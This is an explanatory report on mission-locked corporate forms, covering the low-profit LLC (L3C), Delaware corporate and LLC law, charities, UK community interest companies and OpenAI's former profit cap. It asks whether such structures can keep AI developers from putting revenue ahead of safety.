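# Mission-locked corporate structures: the L3C, legal profit limits and the protection of safety goals at AI developers

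## Ordinary companies, charities and the forms between them

A mission lock is any arrangement that makes a company's purpose hard for its owners or managers to change or ignore. Founders have used mission locks at companies that sell ice cream and outdoor clothing, and more recently at developers of artificial intelligence (AI), where the purpose usually includes building the technology safely. Several US states offer a ready-made form with a similar aim, the low-profit limited liability company (L3C), which must by statute put a charitable or educational purpose ahead of earning income. No leading AI developer appears to have become an L3C. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, built their own structures from parts of company, charity and trust law.

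Whether any of these arrangements can stop an AI developer from putting revenue ahead of safety depends heavily on ordinary rules about who runs a company and who can replace them. In the United States, those rules come mainly from the state where a company incorporates, wherever its offices are. Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. *About Delaware's General Corporation Law*, published by the state, describes its corporation statute as essentially a specialized contract law between a corporation's managers and its investors. Labor, competition and environmental rules are in other laws. The statute determines who makes a company's decisions, but it sets no standard for how safe a product must be.

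### Shares, directors and the charter

A corporation raises money by selling shares. A share usually gives its holder a vote and a claim on part of any profit the company pays out. Shareholders can lose what they paid, but they do not ordinarily owe the company's debts. They also do not run the business, though people commonly assume they do, according to Open Casebook, an online collection of law school textbooks. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* gives that job to a board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive and sets the company's long-term plans.

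Stockholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director without giving a reason. The main exception is for boards whose members serve staggered terms.

The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a corporation files with the state. It works like a contract whose terms the first investors can negotiate, while later investors, as Open Casebook explains, accept the terms already in place. A charter has to state a purpose, but section 102 of the Delaware Code allows "any lawful act or activity", and the typical charter is no more specific than that. Founders can add other terms, such as giving one class of shares the right to elect certain directors or requiring more than a simple majority for particular decisions. Most mission locks in Delaware companies start from terms like these.

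Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty. In an ordinary corporation, they owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Under the duty of loyalty, as the State of Delaware describes it in *The Delaware Way*, directors must pursue the corporation's best interests in good faith and may not use their position for private gain or break the law to make a profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, but Delaware courts intervene only in cases of gross negligence. A corporation's charter may excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones.

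The business judgment rule also protects directors who have no conflict of interest. Under this rule, courts do not second-guess their informed, good-faith decisions, even when those decisions turn out badly. If most of the board has a personal stake in a deal, the rule may not apply, and the directors may have to show that the deal was fair. Section 144 of the Delaware Code shields such a deal if properly informed directors without a stake approve it in good faith, or if disinterested stockholders do.

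Suppose an AI company's new model fails one of the company's own safety tests days before a large customer expects it, and a delay would lose the company the contract. If the board studies the results and decides to wait, it has little to fear from a court, because it can tie the delay to the company's long-term interests. It also has little to fear if it releases the model after studying the results, so long as it breaks no law. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) grant that this legal deference gives safety-minded managers significant leeway. But they still expect Delaware's norm of maximizing stockholders' wealth, together with the habits and incentives around it, to push managers toward profit. Stockholders are therefore more likely to dismiss a cautious board than to sue it.

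### Limited liability companies

A limited liability company (LLC) protects its owners, called members, from the company's debts much as a corporation does, but leaves most other matters to a contract among them, called an operating agreement. Members can run the business themselves or appoint a manager, and by default the company's income is taxed as their own.

This freedom extends to fiduciary duties. Under section 18-1101 of the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an operating agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate those duties. It may not eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a narrow obligation not to act in bad faith to defeat what the agreement promised. The State of Delaware adds in *Delaware's Alternatives to Corporations* that an agreement must remove duties clearly enough for all investors to understand the bargain.

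LLC members' freedom to set their own terms can help or hurt a mission. Members of an AI company could agree that its manager must put safety before revenue, and could spell out what that means in more detail than corporate law does. They could also agree that the manager owes them nothing beyond good faith. An L3C is an LLC with a purpose required by statute, so much of its protection depends on the agreement its members write, within the limits of their state's law.

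### Charities and their supervisor

Many Delaware charities are nonstock corporations, which have members instead of stockholders and pay no dividends. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the directors of these charities still owe duties of care and loyalty, but owe them to the charity's purposes.

The non-distribution constraint is the rule that most sharply separates a charity from a business. A nonprofit may charge for its services, earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it may not distribute the surplus to those who control it. Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, trace the concept to a 1980 article by the law professor Henry Hansmann. According to *The economics of nonprofit organizations* (2011), the constraint splits ownership, so that those who control the organization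 have no right to the earnings left over after costs. Managers who cannot pocket the savings from a worse service have less reason to provide one. By the same logic, directors of an AI developer who cannot share in the revenue from an early release have less reason to want it, although they may still need that revenue to keep the organization going.

A nonprofit cannot sell shares, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider a serious handicap in a field that needs as much capital as AI. They also see an accountability problem, because nonprofit boards typically choose their own successors and have no stockholders to vote them out or sue them.

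State attorneys general fill part of that gap. Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court, and in a nonprofit usually only the directors and the attorney general have standing to enforce the board's duties. Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives the state's Attorney General primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. Guidance from the California Attorney General shows how far this reaches. A California charity needs the Attorney General's written consent before it can convert into a business corporation, and it must certify that all its charitable assets will go to another charity. That is a form of asset lock, a rule that a company's assets must stay with its public purpose even on sale or closure. (California law calls these charities "public benefit corporations". They are not the for-profit public benefit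 corporations of Delaware, which appear below.)

### Purpose clauses, profit limits and control rights

*Beyond Ben & Jerry's*, by the British law firm Michelmores, describes mission drift as a venture gradually moving away from its original mission, often without any single decisive event. Founders have three main devices for resisting it, and discussions of mission-led business often fail to distinguish between them.

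A purpose clause is the part of a statute or founding document that sets out what a company exists to do. It governs what directors may or must pursue. A profit limit is any legal rule that limits how much of the company's profit or assets its owners may take. Control rights determine who picks and removes the directors.

A company can commit itself to a social mission without limiting the profits it distributes. The UK government's advisory panel on mission-led business used a definition that required a long-term or binding commitment to social impact but let the company distribute all its profits. The Social Impact Investment Taskforce, set up under Britain's presidency of the G8, distinguished "impact-driven businesses", which have no asset lock, from social sector organizations, which have a partial or full one. The meaning of "mission lock" also varies. The World Economic Forum's *Why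 doing good makes for good business* (2015) treats it as an alternative to a "profit lock", while the broader definition used here covers both. The paper also reports that most mission-led businesses were declining profit locks, in some cases because they wanted to raise investment more easily.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) causes the most confusion because its name suggests a charity. It is a for-profit corporation, in this report usually one formed under Delaware law, whose directors must balance profit, the interests of affected people and a stated public benefit. This requirement is a purpose clause. A PBC has no non-distribution constraint, as the law professor Jens Dammann told Engadget for *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, so its owners may take all the profit.

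McDonnell and Rozenshtein put most weight on control rights. They argue that a company can state a public purpose as a pretext and that fiduciary duties and disclosure rules will do little to stop it, whereas changing who chooses the directors changes who holds power. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, study companies that have gone furthest in this direction by installing mission guardians. These are directors, trustees or nonprofit boards that investors do not choose and that have the power to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Fried and Reiter find that this choice rests on three beliefs: the company should serve society at large, directors appointed by investors cannot be trusted to do so, and guardians who answer only to themselves can represent society instead. The last belief is the hardest to defend. Benefit to humanity, unlike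 profit, has no agreed measure, so nobody can write a pay contract that rewards guardians for producing it. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may do too little for the mission or may damage it by doing too much.

In the example of the failed safety test, a purpose clause affects whether the board may or must wait. A profit limit affects how much the owners could lose from the delay. Control rights affect whether stockholders can replace the directors who chose to wait.

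The durability of any of these devices depends on the rule for changing it. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a corporation can rewrite the purposes in its charter if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve. In a company with 100 voting shares, 51 are enough, and the same 51 can usually replace a board that refuses to propose the change. Founders can require 80 votes instead, so that 21 shares can block a change. Holders of 51 shares cannot first delete the 80-vote rule, because the statute requires the same 80 votes to remove it. A class of shares also gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. A guardian that holds a class of shares with the right to elect directors can therefore block an amendment that would remove that right. The 80-vote rule still protects the company's purposes only while holders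 of at least 21 shares are willing to block a change.

Five legal forms provide the starting points below, and a company's own documents can add to them. The UK community interest company, a form for social enterprises, has its own regulator.

| Form | Purpose clause | Profit limit | Control rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Any lawful business | None | Stockholders elect and remove directors |
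| PBC | Directors must balance profit, affected people and a stated public benefit | None | Stockholders elect and remove directors |
| L3C | Charitable or educational purpose ahead of income | No fixed cap on payouts | Members, on terms they set by contract |
| UK community interest company | Benefit to a community | Asset lock and limits on dividends | Members, with a regulator able to intervene |
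| Nonprofit corporation | Charitable or other nonprofit purpose | Non-distribution constraint | Usually the board itself, under the attorney general's supervision |

The PBC and the ordinary corporation are identical on profit and control. In every for-profit form, the owners choose the directors unless the company's documents provide otherwise. In a lecture on corporate law and AI, Gadinis (2026) lists Anthropic and, since October 2025, OpenAI's business as PBCs. Any difference in control between them and an ordinary company therefore comes from arrangements they added themselves.

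### What counts as overriding a safety goal

McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual corporate forms on the theory that a company focused only on profit will make unsafe choices when they are more profitable. OpenAI began as a pure charity but found that donations did not cover its costs. In 2019 it wrote, in a passage Engadget quotes, that it knew of no existing structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission.

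Such structures should be judged by what happens when safety and money conflict. A company overrides a safety goal when its own safety standard requires it to wait, but it trains, releases or sells an AI system anyway because waiting costs money. The standard might be a rule that no model goes to customers until certain tests are complete. A company that follows this rule has not overridden it, even if the rule is too weak.

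Whether a board has overridden its safety goal also depends on its motive. It has done so if it read an ambiguous test result correctly and released the model anyway to keep a contract, but if it misread the result, it made a mistake. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which happened, since few boards would record in their minutes that they released a model to keep a contract.

A narrow reading of the definition would miss some of the behavior that mission locks exist to prevent. A company that never adopts a safety standard has none to override, and a company that has one can lower it shortly before a launch and then comply with the new version. If the cost of waiting drove the change, the effect on safety is the same as if the company had ignored the old standard. The evidence should therefore include how a company changes its safety rules as well as what it releases.

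## What a low-profit limited liability company is

*Vermont's Social Hybrid Pioneers* (Schmidt, 2012) dates the L3C to April 2008, when Vermont recognized it as a new kind of business entity. Most later L3C statutes resemble Vermont's. Vermont's current L3C law consists of three short sections, 4161 to 4163 (Vermont Statutes Online, *Limited Liability Companies*).

### The tests in Vermont's statute

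An LLC becomes an L3C by electing to be one. Under section 4161, it keeps that status only while it meets the requirements in section 4162, and it must operate to meet them at all times.

An L3C must significantly further one or more charitable or educational purposes. Vermont defines those purposes by reference to section 170(c)(2)(B) of the federal Internal Revenue Code, part of the rules on tax-deductible gifts. Vermont's statute does not define "significantly". A company could apparently run a large commercial business alongside its charitable work and still meet this requirement, as long as the charitable work was substantial.

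The company must also be one that its founders would not have formed without its charitable or educational purpose. If a couple opens a bakery to make a living and later starts training former prisoners there, the bakery fails this test, however good the training is. It would pass if they had opened it to provide the training.

Producing income or increasing the value of property may not be a significant purpose of an L3C. This is the closest Vermont's statute comes to a profit limit. It sets no ceiling on what an L3C may earn, what it may pay its members or what return an investor may receive, unlike the rules for forms that cap payouts, such as the UK community interest company. Section 4162 adds that significant income or capital gains are not conclusive evidence of a forbidden purpose "in the absence of other factors". If an L3C develops a drug for a rare disease and the drug sells far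 better than expected, the sales alone do not end the company's L3C status. The statute does not list the other factors, but a business plan built around revenue targets would be an obvious candidate.

Finally, the company may have no political or legislative purpose, again as federal tax law defines it. This rule is stricter than the one on income, because even a minor political purpose breaks it.

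A company that fails any one of these tests immediately stops being an L3C. Under section 4163, it continues as an LLC and must remove "L3C" from its name. The section imposes no fine and does not require the company to give up assets or past profits. The same rule was in the 2008 definition, which Justia's *§ 3001 Definitions* (2012) reproduces from the earlier code.

Nobody checks a company when it becomes an L3C either. Callison and Vestal point out in *The L3C Illusion* (2012) that a charity has to apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for recognition, while a Vermont LLC becomes an L3C by designating itself as one in its articles of organization, the document it files with the state. The articles do not have to name the company's charitable purpose.

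### Program-related investments

The tests imitate tax rules for private foundations, which are charities that get most of their money from a few donors or from their own investments. Robert Lang, who ran a private foundation in the United States, had the idea for the L3C in 2005. In *The L3C, History, Basic Construct, and Legal Framework* (Lang and Minnigh), an edited transcript of a 2010 symposium session, Lang explains that since 1969 federal law has required these foundations to spend about 5% of their assets on charitable purposes each year. Most do this by making grants, which they never get back.

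The 1969 law also allows foundations to make program-related investments, which are meant to further their charitable purpose, not chiefly to earn a return. According to Callison and Vestal, a foundation with $1 million in assets must generally distribute $50,000 a year or pay a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a $50,000 program-related investment meets this requirement. The investment is also exempt from a tax on imprudent investments and from a rule that generally stops a foundation from owning more than 20% of a business. In return, the foundation must make sure that the company spends the money on the agreed purpose and report to the IRS on how it was used.

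An investment qualifies if its primary purpose is to further the foundation's own charitable work, producing income or capital gains is not a significant purpose, and it has no political purpose. Lang's group applied these conditions to the company receiving the money. Marcus Owens, who had headed the IRS division for exempt organizations for ten years, drafted the text.

Lang wanted to make these investments easier because foundations hardly used them. In 2006 and 2007, according to figures Callison and Vestal cite, foundations put $742 million into program-related investments out of $91.9 billion in charitable distributions, or about 0.8%. Lang blamed legal caution. A foundation that misjudges an investment can owe penalties, so many wanted a private letter ruling, in which the IRS says in advance whether an investment qualifies, though the law does not require one. Lang estimated that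 a ruling cost $50,000 to $100,000 in legal fees and took 18 months. He hoped foundations would be more comfortable with a company whose legal form already contained the federal conditions.

The name has caused confusion. Lang used "low profit" for businesses that can cover their costs but return only about 0% to 6%, too little for ordinary investors. He did not mean that an L3C or its investors could never make a substantial profit. *The L3C* (Woodrow and Davis, 2009), an early explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, says that an L3C can make a profit of 1% to 10%, but Vermont's statute contains no such range.

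Lang presented the idea at an Aspen Institute conference in 2006. Supporters first proposed a bill in North Carolina in 2007, and Vermont's governor signed the first L3C act on April 30, 2008.

### Layered finance

Lang's supporters expected the L3C to combine charitable and commercial money in layers, which they called tranches. A foundation accepts the most risk for the lowest return, which leaves more money and less risk for the other investors. Suppose an L3C needs $10 million and raises it as follows.

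| Investor | Amount | Yearly return | Yearly cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $2 million | 1% | $20,000 |
| Socially motivated investors | $3 million | 3% | $90,000 |
| Commercial investors | $5 million | 8% | $400,000 |
| All investors | $10 million | 5.1% | $510,000 |

If every investor wanted 8%, the company would need $800,000 a year to pay them. With layers, it needs $510,000. The foundation gives up $140,000 of the difference and the socially motivated investors give up $150,000. A business that can earn only 5.1% on its capital can therefore offer half of its investors 8%.

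The foundation also takes the first losses. If the company closes with only $8 million left to return, the foundation loses its whole $2 million and the other investors get their money back. A chart in the Minneapolis Fed's *Community Dividend* (2009) uses a milder mix, with a quarter of the money at 1%, a quarter at 3% and half at 6%, for an overall 4%.

### The case against the form

Business lawyers began attacking the L3C soon after Vermont's act. Two of the most persistent were Daniel Kleinberger, a law professor who had helped write model LLC legislation, and William Callison, a practicing lawyer. Their paper *When the law is understood* (Kleinberger and Callison, 2009) called the concept "fundamentally flawed, needlessly risky, and at best counterproductive". The American Bar Association's business law section made a fuller case in a 2012 letter urging a Minnesota legislator to oppose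 an L3C bill. The letter, published as *ABA Business Law Section, on behalf of its committees on LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2012), states that it does not represent the policy of the association as a whole.

The critics' main complaint was that the form brings no tax advantage. Under federal law, a program-related investment must further the purposes of the particular foundation making it, while an L3C under Vermont's statute can further any charitable or educational purpose. Callison and Vestal give the example of a suburban charter school organized as an L3C. The school serves education, but a foundation set up to help distressed urban neighborhoods could not make a program-related investment in it. Every foundation therefore has to do the same checks on an L3C as on any other company. It can also invest in an ordinary LLC, as the IRS confirmed in a 2006 ruling on a fund for businesses in poor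 communities. The bar section's letter quotes a lawyer who had closed more than 250 program-related investments and "never felt the need for an L3C".

Lang's group had hoped to close this gap with a federal bill under which an investment in an L3C would be presumed to qualify unless someone showed otherwise. Supporters drafted versions in 2008 and 2009, but neither was formally introduced in Congress.

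Layered finance raised a more serious problem, because a charity may not use its assets to benefit private people except incidentally. In the $10 million example, the foundation takes the biggest risk for a 1% return so that commercial investors can earn 8% with less risk. The bar section warned that a foundation could lose its tax exemption over such a deal. The 2006 ruling provides little support for these deals, since the foundation and the other investors in that fund shared risks and returns equally. Kleinberger and Callison accepted that a carefully built layered deal might survive IRS scrutiny, but they objected to promoting it as a ready-made option for foundations.

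The critics also found an apparent drafting mistake. Under the federal rule, producing income may not be a significant purpose of the *foundation's investment*, which leaves other investors free to seek a profit. Vermont's statute applies the same restriction to the *whole company*. An L3C that promises commercial investors $400,000 a year would seem to have producing income as a significant purpose. If so, the company loses its L3C status by using the financing that Lang designed the form to attract. A defender could answer that paying investors is only a means to the charitable end. The statute does not rule out that reading, but an investor deciding whether to put in $5 million would want more certainty.

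Callison and Vestal also worried that a dishonest founder could register an L3C with no real charitable purpose and exploit the goodwill attached to the name. Colorado's attorney general and secretary of state testified against an L3C bill, citing the risk of charitable fraud. The bar section thought small foundations without expert lawyers were most likely to be misled, because they might assume that a legislature would not normally create a special kind of company unless it had some special benefit.

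### What defenders answer

Lang and Elizabeth Minnigh, a tax lawyer who worked with him, conceded some of this. Minnigh agreed that a foundation can invest in an ordinary LLC and must match each investment to its own purposes. In her view, the statute is only a starting point, and the operating agreement does "the heavy lifting". Lang suggested giving a foundation its own class of membership, with a veto over changes to the mission. Minnigh expected foundations to be the first to respond when an L3C strayed from its mission, with loss of L3C status as the threat.

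On the tax risk, Lang relied on Owens, who had told him that the IRS never saw program-related investments as an enforcement problem while Owens worked there. That is reassuring about the past, but Woodrow and Davis report that the few foundations making such investments mostly lent money to charities, which does not enrich commercial investors in the way a layered deal can.

John Tyler, general counsel of the Kauffman Foundation, defended the L3C on different grounds in *Negating the Legal Problem of Having "Two Masters"* (2012). He addressed the worry that managers cannot serve charity and profit at once, arguing that L3C statutes rank the two, so managers know which comes first and owe their fiduciary duties accordingly. Callison and Vestal replied that Vermont applied its ordinary LLC duties to L3C managers and gave them no special guidance. The bar section added that the statute's wording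 does not by itself put social benefit ahead of investors' interests in every conflict.

Tyler's argument works better for protecting managers than for controlling them. If an investor complains that a manager gave up income for the mission, the manager can cite section 4162 and say the investor joined a company with that purpose. A manager who puts income ahead of the mission faces a much weaker constraint, because the company can lose its L3C status and keep operating.

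In *Seven Ways to Strengthen and Improve the L3C*, Brewer accepted most of the criticism of the L3C but proposed changes to save it. He agreed with Tyler about fiduciary duties but thought a well-written agreement for an ordinary LLC could do the same. He first proposed requiring every L3C to have at least one tax-exempt charity as a member with a real economic stake. Federal tax law would then push that charity to keep some control over the company. He would also repair the drafting mistake by applying the charitable tests to particular ownership interests instead of the whole company. Other proposals would make L3Cs publish financial information, register with state charity regulators and, above a certain size, pay for an audit, and would let a charity transfer its interest or withdraw its capital at any time. Vermont's three L3C sections contain none of these changes.

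### How far the form has spread

States adopted the L3C quickly at first. Michigan, Wyoming, Utah and Illinois followed Vermont in 2009, and Louisiana, Maine and North Carolina had joined them by the end of 2010. Maine adopted it in the same year that its Secretary of State issued a report that Callison and Vestal describe as strongly critical of the form. They understood Maine's vote to be part of a compromise over other changes to LLC law. Rhode Island became the ninth state to adopt the form.

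After that, adoption stalled. Brewer counted at least eighteen states that had considered L3C bills without passing them. The benefit corporation, a rival form without the L3C's ties to foundation tax law, started later, but twelve states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by early 2013.

In June 2013, North Carolina, where supporters had proposed the first L3C bill, became the first state to repeal its L3C statute. The state's bar association had pushed for the repeal. Cohen (2014) reported in *Social Responsibility or Marketing Ploy?* that eight states and two tribal nations, the Oglala Sioux and the Crow, still chartered L3Cs in May 2014. That count may have changed since, but Vermont's statute remained in force after the state's 2025 legislative session.

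Recent counts of L3Cs are hard to find. Minnigh mentioned a little over 100 in February 2010. Lang blamed the slow start on the financial crisis, which hit foundations a few months after Vermont's act, but that does not explain why the form was still struggling years later. Manny, a law professor at New York University, said the form had not achieved its goal of attracting program-related investments. Xia argued in *Can the L3C Spur Private Foundation Program-Related Investment?* that it would not significantly increase these investments because foundations still have to judge each one separately.

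### A frontier AI developer as an L3C

Suppose a group of researchers forms an L3C in Vermont to build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. Under its operating agreement, the company's purpose is to develop advanced AI safely for the benefit of the public. It sells access to its models, pays its staff partly in equity and needs tens of billions of dollars for chips and data centers.

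Developing safe AI can probably count as a charitable purpose. OpenAI began as a charity with a similar aim. Vermont's statute mentions only charitable and educational purposes, although the federal provision it refers to also lists scientific ones. The omission may not matter much, since federal tax regulations treat advancing science as a kind of charity. Publishing safety research and training people to do it would fit easily within these purposes.

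Selling a chatbot to businesses, however, is not charitable merely because the public benefits from the product. Callison and Vestal note, for example, that the IRS has generally been unwilling to treat newspaper publishing as charitable. The company would have to show that its research and other public work were significant in their own right, which would be difficult if the research took up 2% of the budget. The statute gives no measure of significance.

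Passing the test would also be weak evidence of safety, because an L3C can rely on any charitable or educational purpose. If this company offered free tutoring to millions of students, it could release a model that had failed the company's own safety tests and still significantly further education. Founders who want the law to protect a particular safety standard would have to write that standard into the operating agreement.

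One test is whether the founders would have formed the company without its safety goal. Founders who left better-paid jobs because they feared unsafe AI can make a good case that they would not have, but those who could have raised the same money for the same products without mentioning safety cannot. A weakness of the test is that it concerns the company's formation, so evidence of what the founders wanted in the first year may satisfy it long after they have left.

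The L3C statute does not forbid staff from holding equity. Members of an LLC can divide ownership and profits as they choose, and Lang saw financial incentives for the organizers as one reason to use a for-profit form. But companies give engineers equity partly so that they will work to make it more valuable, and an L3C is not allowed to have increasing the value of property as a significant purpose. A modest grant to help recruit researchers is easy to defend. If most of the staff's pay depends on the company's next valuation, however, this begins to look like one of the "other factors" that can make high income evidence of a forbidden purpose.

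The tests don't limit how much an L3C can raise, but tens of billions of dollars would be hard to find on terms that fit them. If the company wanted $20 billion and foundations supplied a fifth, as in the layered example, they would have to put in $4 billion. That is more than five times what all US private foundations put into program-related investments in 2006 and 2007 combined. Foundations may invest more now, but few could make a large investment in one company.

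Most of the money would therefore have to come from commercial investors, who would be unlikely to accept 8% for the risks of frontier AI. If the commercial investors in the $10 million example wanted 25% instead, the yearly cost would rise from $510,000 to $1.36 million, or 13.6% of the capital. The foundation's sacrifice would make little difference, and the company would need to earn a great deal just to pay for its funding. It could still argue that income was only a means to safe AI, but that is harder to believe when it has promised large returns to the investors who supplied nearly all of its money.

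An L3C would fail the political test if changing the law became one of its purposes, even a small one. This could be a problem for an AI developer that takes its mission seriously, because if it worried about competitors cutting corners, it might well want a law that requires everyone to test their models. An ordinary company could campaign for the same law without risking its legal form.

The members of an L3C can turn it into an ordinary company, most easily without a conversion. If the company fails any of the tests, it immediately becomes an ordinary LLC and has to change its name. Section 4163 does not require investors to vote on the change. A California charity, by contrast, cannot become a business corporation without the attorney general's consent.

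Turning the L3C into a corporation takes more work. LLCs are mainly for businesses whose ownership interests do not trade publicly, so a developer that wanted to sell shares to the public would probably need to convert. Under section 4144, all members entitled to vote must approve the conversion unless the company's documents say otherwise. A company with hundreds of staff members and investors would probably replace this default with a majority vote, which the statute allows. The new corporation would keep all of the old company's property.

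Founders could make leaving harder by using section 4003, which lets an operating agreement require an outsider's approval for any amendment. A safety charity could then hold a veto without owning part of the company. The founders would need to extend the veto to conversions, because a conversion can replace the agreement. They would also need to put the safety purpose in the agreement so that it survives the loss of L3C status. But an ordinary LLC can include the same kind of veto, according to the bar section's letter, so L3C status adds no protection here.

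If the company succeeded, a foundation that held that veto as an investor would tend to leave. Lang himself advised foundations to sell their stake once an L3C regularly makes commercial profits that it cannot reinvest in the mission. In the fund that the IRS approved in 2006, the foundation could likewise leave any investment that had become too successful to qualify. At an AI developer, that moment could come just as a delayed release began to cost a lot of money. A foundation could insist on getting its money back if the company abandoned its purpose, but a demand for $50 million would put little pressure on a developer that had raised $20 billion.

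## Whether a limit on profit changes what a company does

Vermont's L3C statute sets no numerical cap on distributions to members. The UK community interest company (CIC) has one, and OpenAI had one from 2019 to 2025. Supporters of profit limits want more of a company's gains to reach the public. They also hope that owners who cannot gain from extra risk will stop pressing the company to take it, which is the claim that matters for AI safety.

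### The UK dividend cap and asset lock

A CIC is a limited company whose activities must benefit a community. Its founders decide whether private shareholders can receive dividends. If so, total dividends may not exceed 35% of the company's profits, according to the April 2025 version of the UK government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*. The rest must stay in the business or go to the community.

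The asset lock stops shareholders from taking the money in other ways. A CIC may sell property at full market value, but it may not give property to its shareholders or directors. It may not buy back shares for more than the holders paid. When it closes, shareholders recover their original investment and any unpaid dividends, and the rest goes to a charity or another body with an asset lock. A loan whose interest depends on the CIC's performance may pay no more than 20% a year, because investors could otherwise take profits as interest. Ordinary commercial loans have no such limit.

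Unlike an L3C, a CIC cannot become an ordinary company. It can only dissolve or become a charity. But CICs are lightly supervised. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, counted more than 37,000 of them. Their regulator, a part-time official with nine colleagues, received 36 new complaints in 2024–25 and opened no formal investigations. The government plans to merge the regulator's office with Companies House, the UK company registry.

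Until October 2014, the rules also capped yearly dividends at 20% of what shareholders had paid for their shares. The regulator decided to drop this limit after complaints that the rules put investors off, according to Muckle LLP's *CIC Regulator favours reform of dividend and interest caps* (2014). The CIC Regulator's *Community Interest Companies*, a response to the consultation, describes a survey that 7,085 CICs were invited to take. The survey report also favored considering an end to the link between dividends and share price.

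The 2014 change affects incentives because it removed the point beyond which shareholders gained nothing from extra profit. Suppose a CIC's shareholders had paid £1 million for their shares. Under the old rules they could receive at most 35% of the profit, and no more than £200,000 a year. They reached that limit when profit was about £571,000, and any profit above that brought them nothing. Under the current rules they can receive up to £35 of every extra £100, however profitable the company becomes. An owner who receives 35% of every gain has less money at stake than one who receives all of it, but will prefer the same business plan, because both earn more when the company does.

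British Columbia's version, the community contribution company, also limits payouts by percentage. Culley and Horwitz (2014) report in *Profits v. Purpose* that it can pay out up to 40% of its annual profits, plus any unused allowance from earlier years. On closure, its shareholders can take up to 60% of the assets.

### OpenAI's return cap

When OpenAI (2019) created a for-profit arm, it capped the total each investor could receive instead of setting a percentage limit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. If that stake grew to be worth $1.5 billion, the other $500 million would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. The company negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to offer lower multiples as the risk fell. It also capped employees' equity.

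A cap of 100 times their investment still allowed investors very large profits. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the law scholar Gad Weiss, cites critics who thought the cap was too high to matter. OpenAI, however, was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It expected that if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

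Later investors got less generous terms. Weiss mentions a rumor that returns on Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 were capped at 20 times. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, apparently for new investors. The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 200 times after four years and 600 times after ten.

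By late 2024, investors wanted the cap removed altogether. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that year on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured and gave investors uncapped shares. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that included removing the cap, according to Fortune (2025), and it completed the restructuring that October. All its owners now hold ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company.

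The nonprofit received 26% of the business, then worth about $130 billion, in place of the excess profits. OpenAI also gave it a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

### The argument for a cap

After the May 2025 announcement, a commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2025) argued that investor pressure would now lead OpenAI to release AI systems faster and with less caution. The usual argument for a profit cap rests on the same reasoning, that limiting investors' returns reduces this pressure.

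The argument for a profit cap assumes that a faster launch makes owners richer, for example because the company wins customers before its rivals do, and that owners can push for one by replacing directors or withholding money. A cap takes away any earnings above a certain level. If the extra money from a fast launch lies above that level, owners lose their financial reason to push for one, and the company comes under less pressure to launch quickly.

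Weiss also assumes that most owners will give up some money to protect the public, but that a large enough profit may tempt them to ignore the danger. A cap reduces this temptation by limiting how much they could gain.

Suppose an AI developer can launch a product quickly or spend longer making it safe. The returns below are multiples of the owners' investment, and a failed launch returns nothing.

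| Launch | Chance of success | Return if it succeeds | Expected return without a cap | Expected return with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, huge market | 60% | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Careful, huge market | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Fast, modest market | 60% | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Careful, modest market | 80% | 10 | 8 | 8 |

In the huge market, owners without a cap prefer the fast launch because it is worth 90 to them and the careful one is worth 80. A cap of 100 reduces the value of the fast launch to 60 and leaves the careful one at 80, so they prefer the careful one. Any cap below about 133 would have this effect, since 60% of 133 is roughly 80.

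In the modest market, neither launch comes near the cap, so the fast launch comes out ahead, 9 to 8, with or without it. A cap of 10 would have reversed that choice. Because a cap that is too high has no effect, founders have to guess, perhaps a decade ahead, how profitable their company could become.

The result also depends on the careful launch being more likely to succeed. That is plausible if an accident would drive customers away, but a delay could instead let a rival take the market. If the fast launch had the 80% chance and the careful one 60%, owners without a cap would expect to receive 120 from the fast launch and 60 from the careful one. With a cap of 100, they would expect 80 and 60, so they would still prefer the fast launch. Capped owners prefer the launch most likely to reach the cap, and in a close race that may be the fast one.

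The danger might also fall entirely on people outside the company, so that both launches have an 80% chance of commercial success. Without a cap, the fast launch is worth 120 to the owners and the careful one 80. With a cap of 100, both are worth 80, so the owners can choose the careful launch without losing money. The case for a cap is most convincing here, although it still relies on the owners caring at least slightly about the public.

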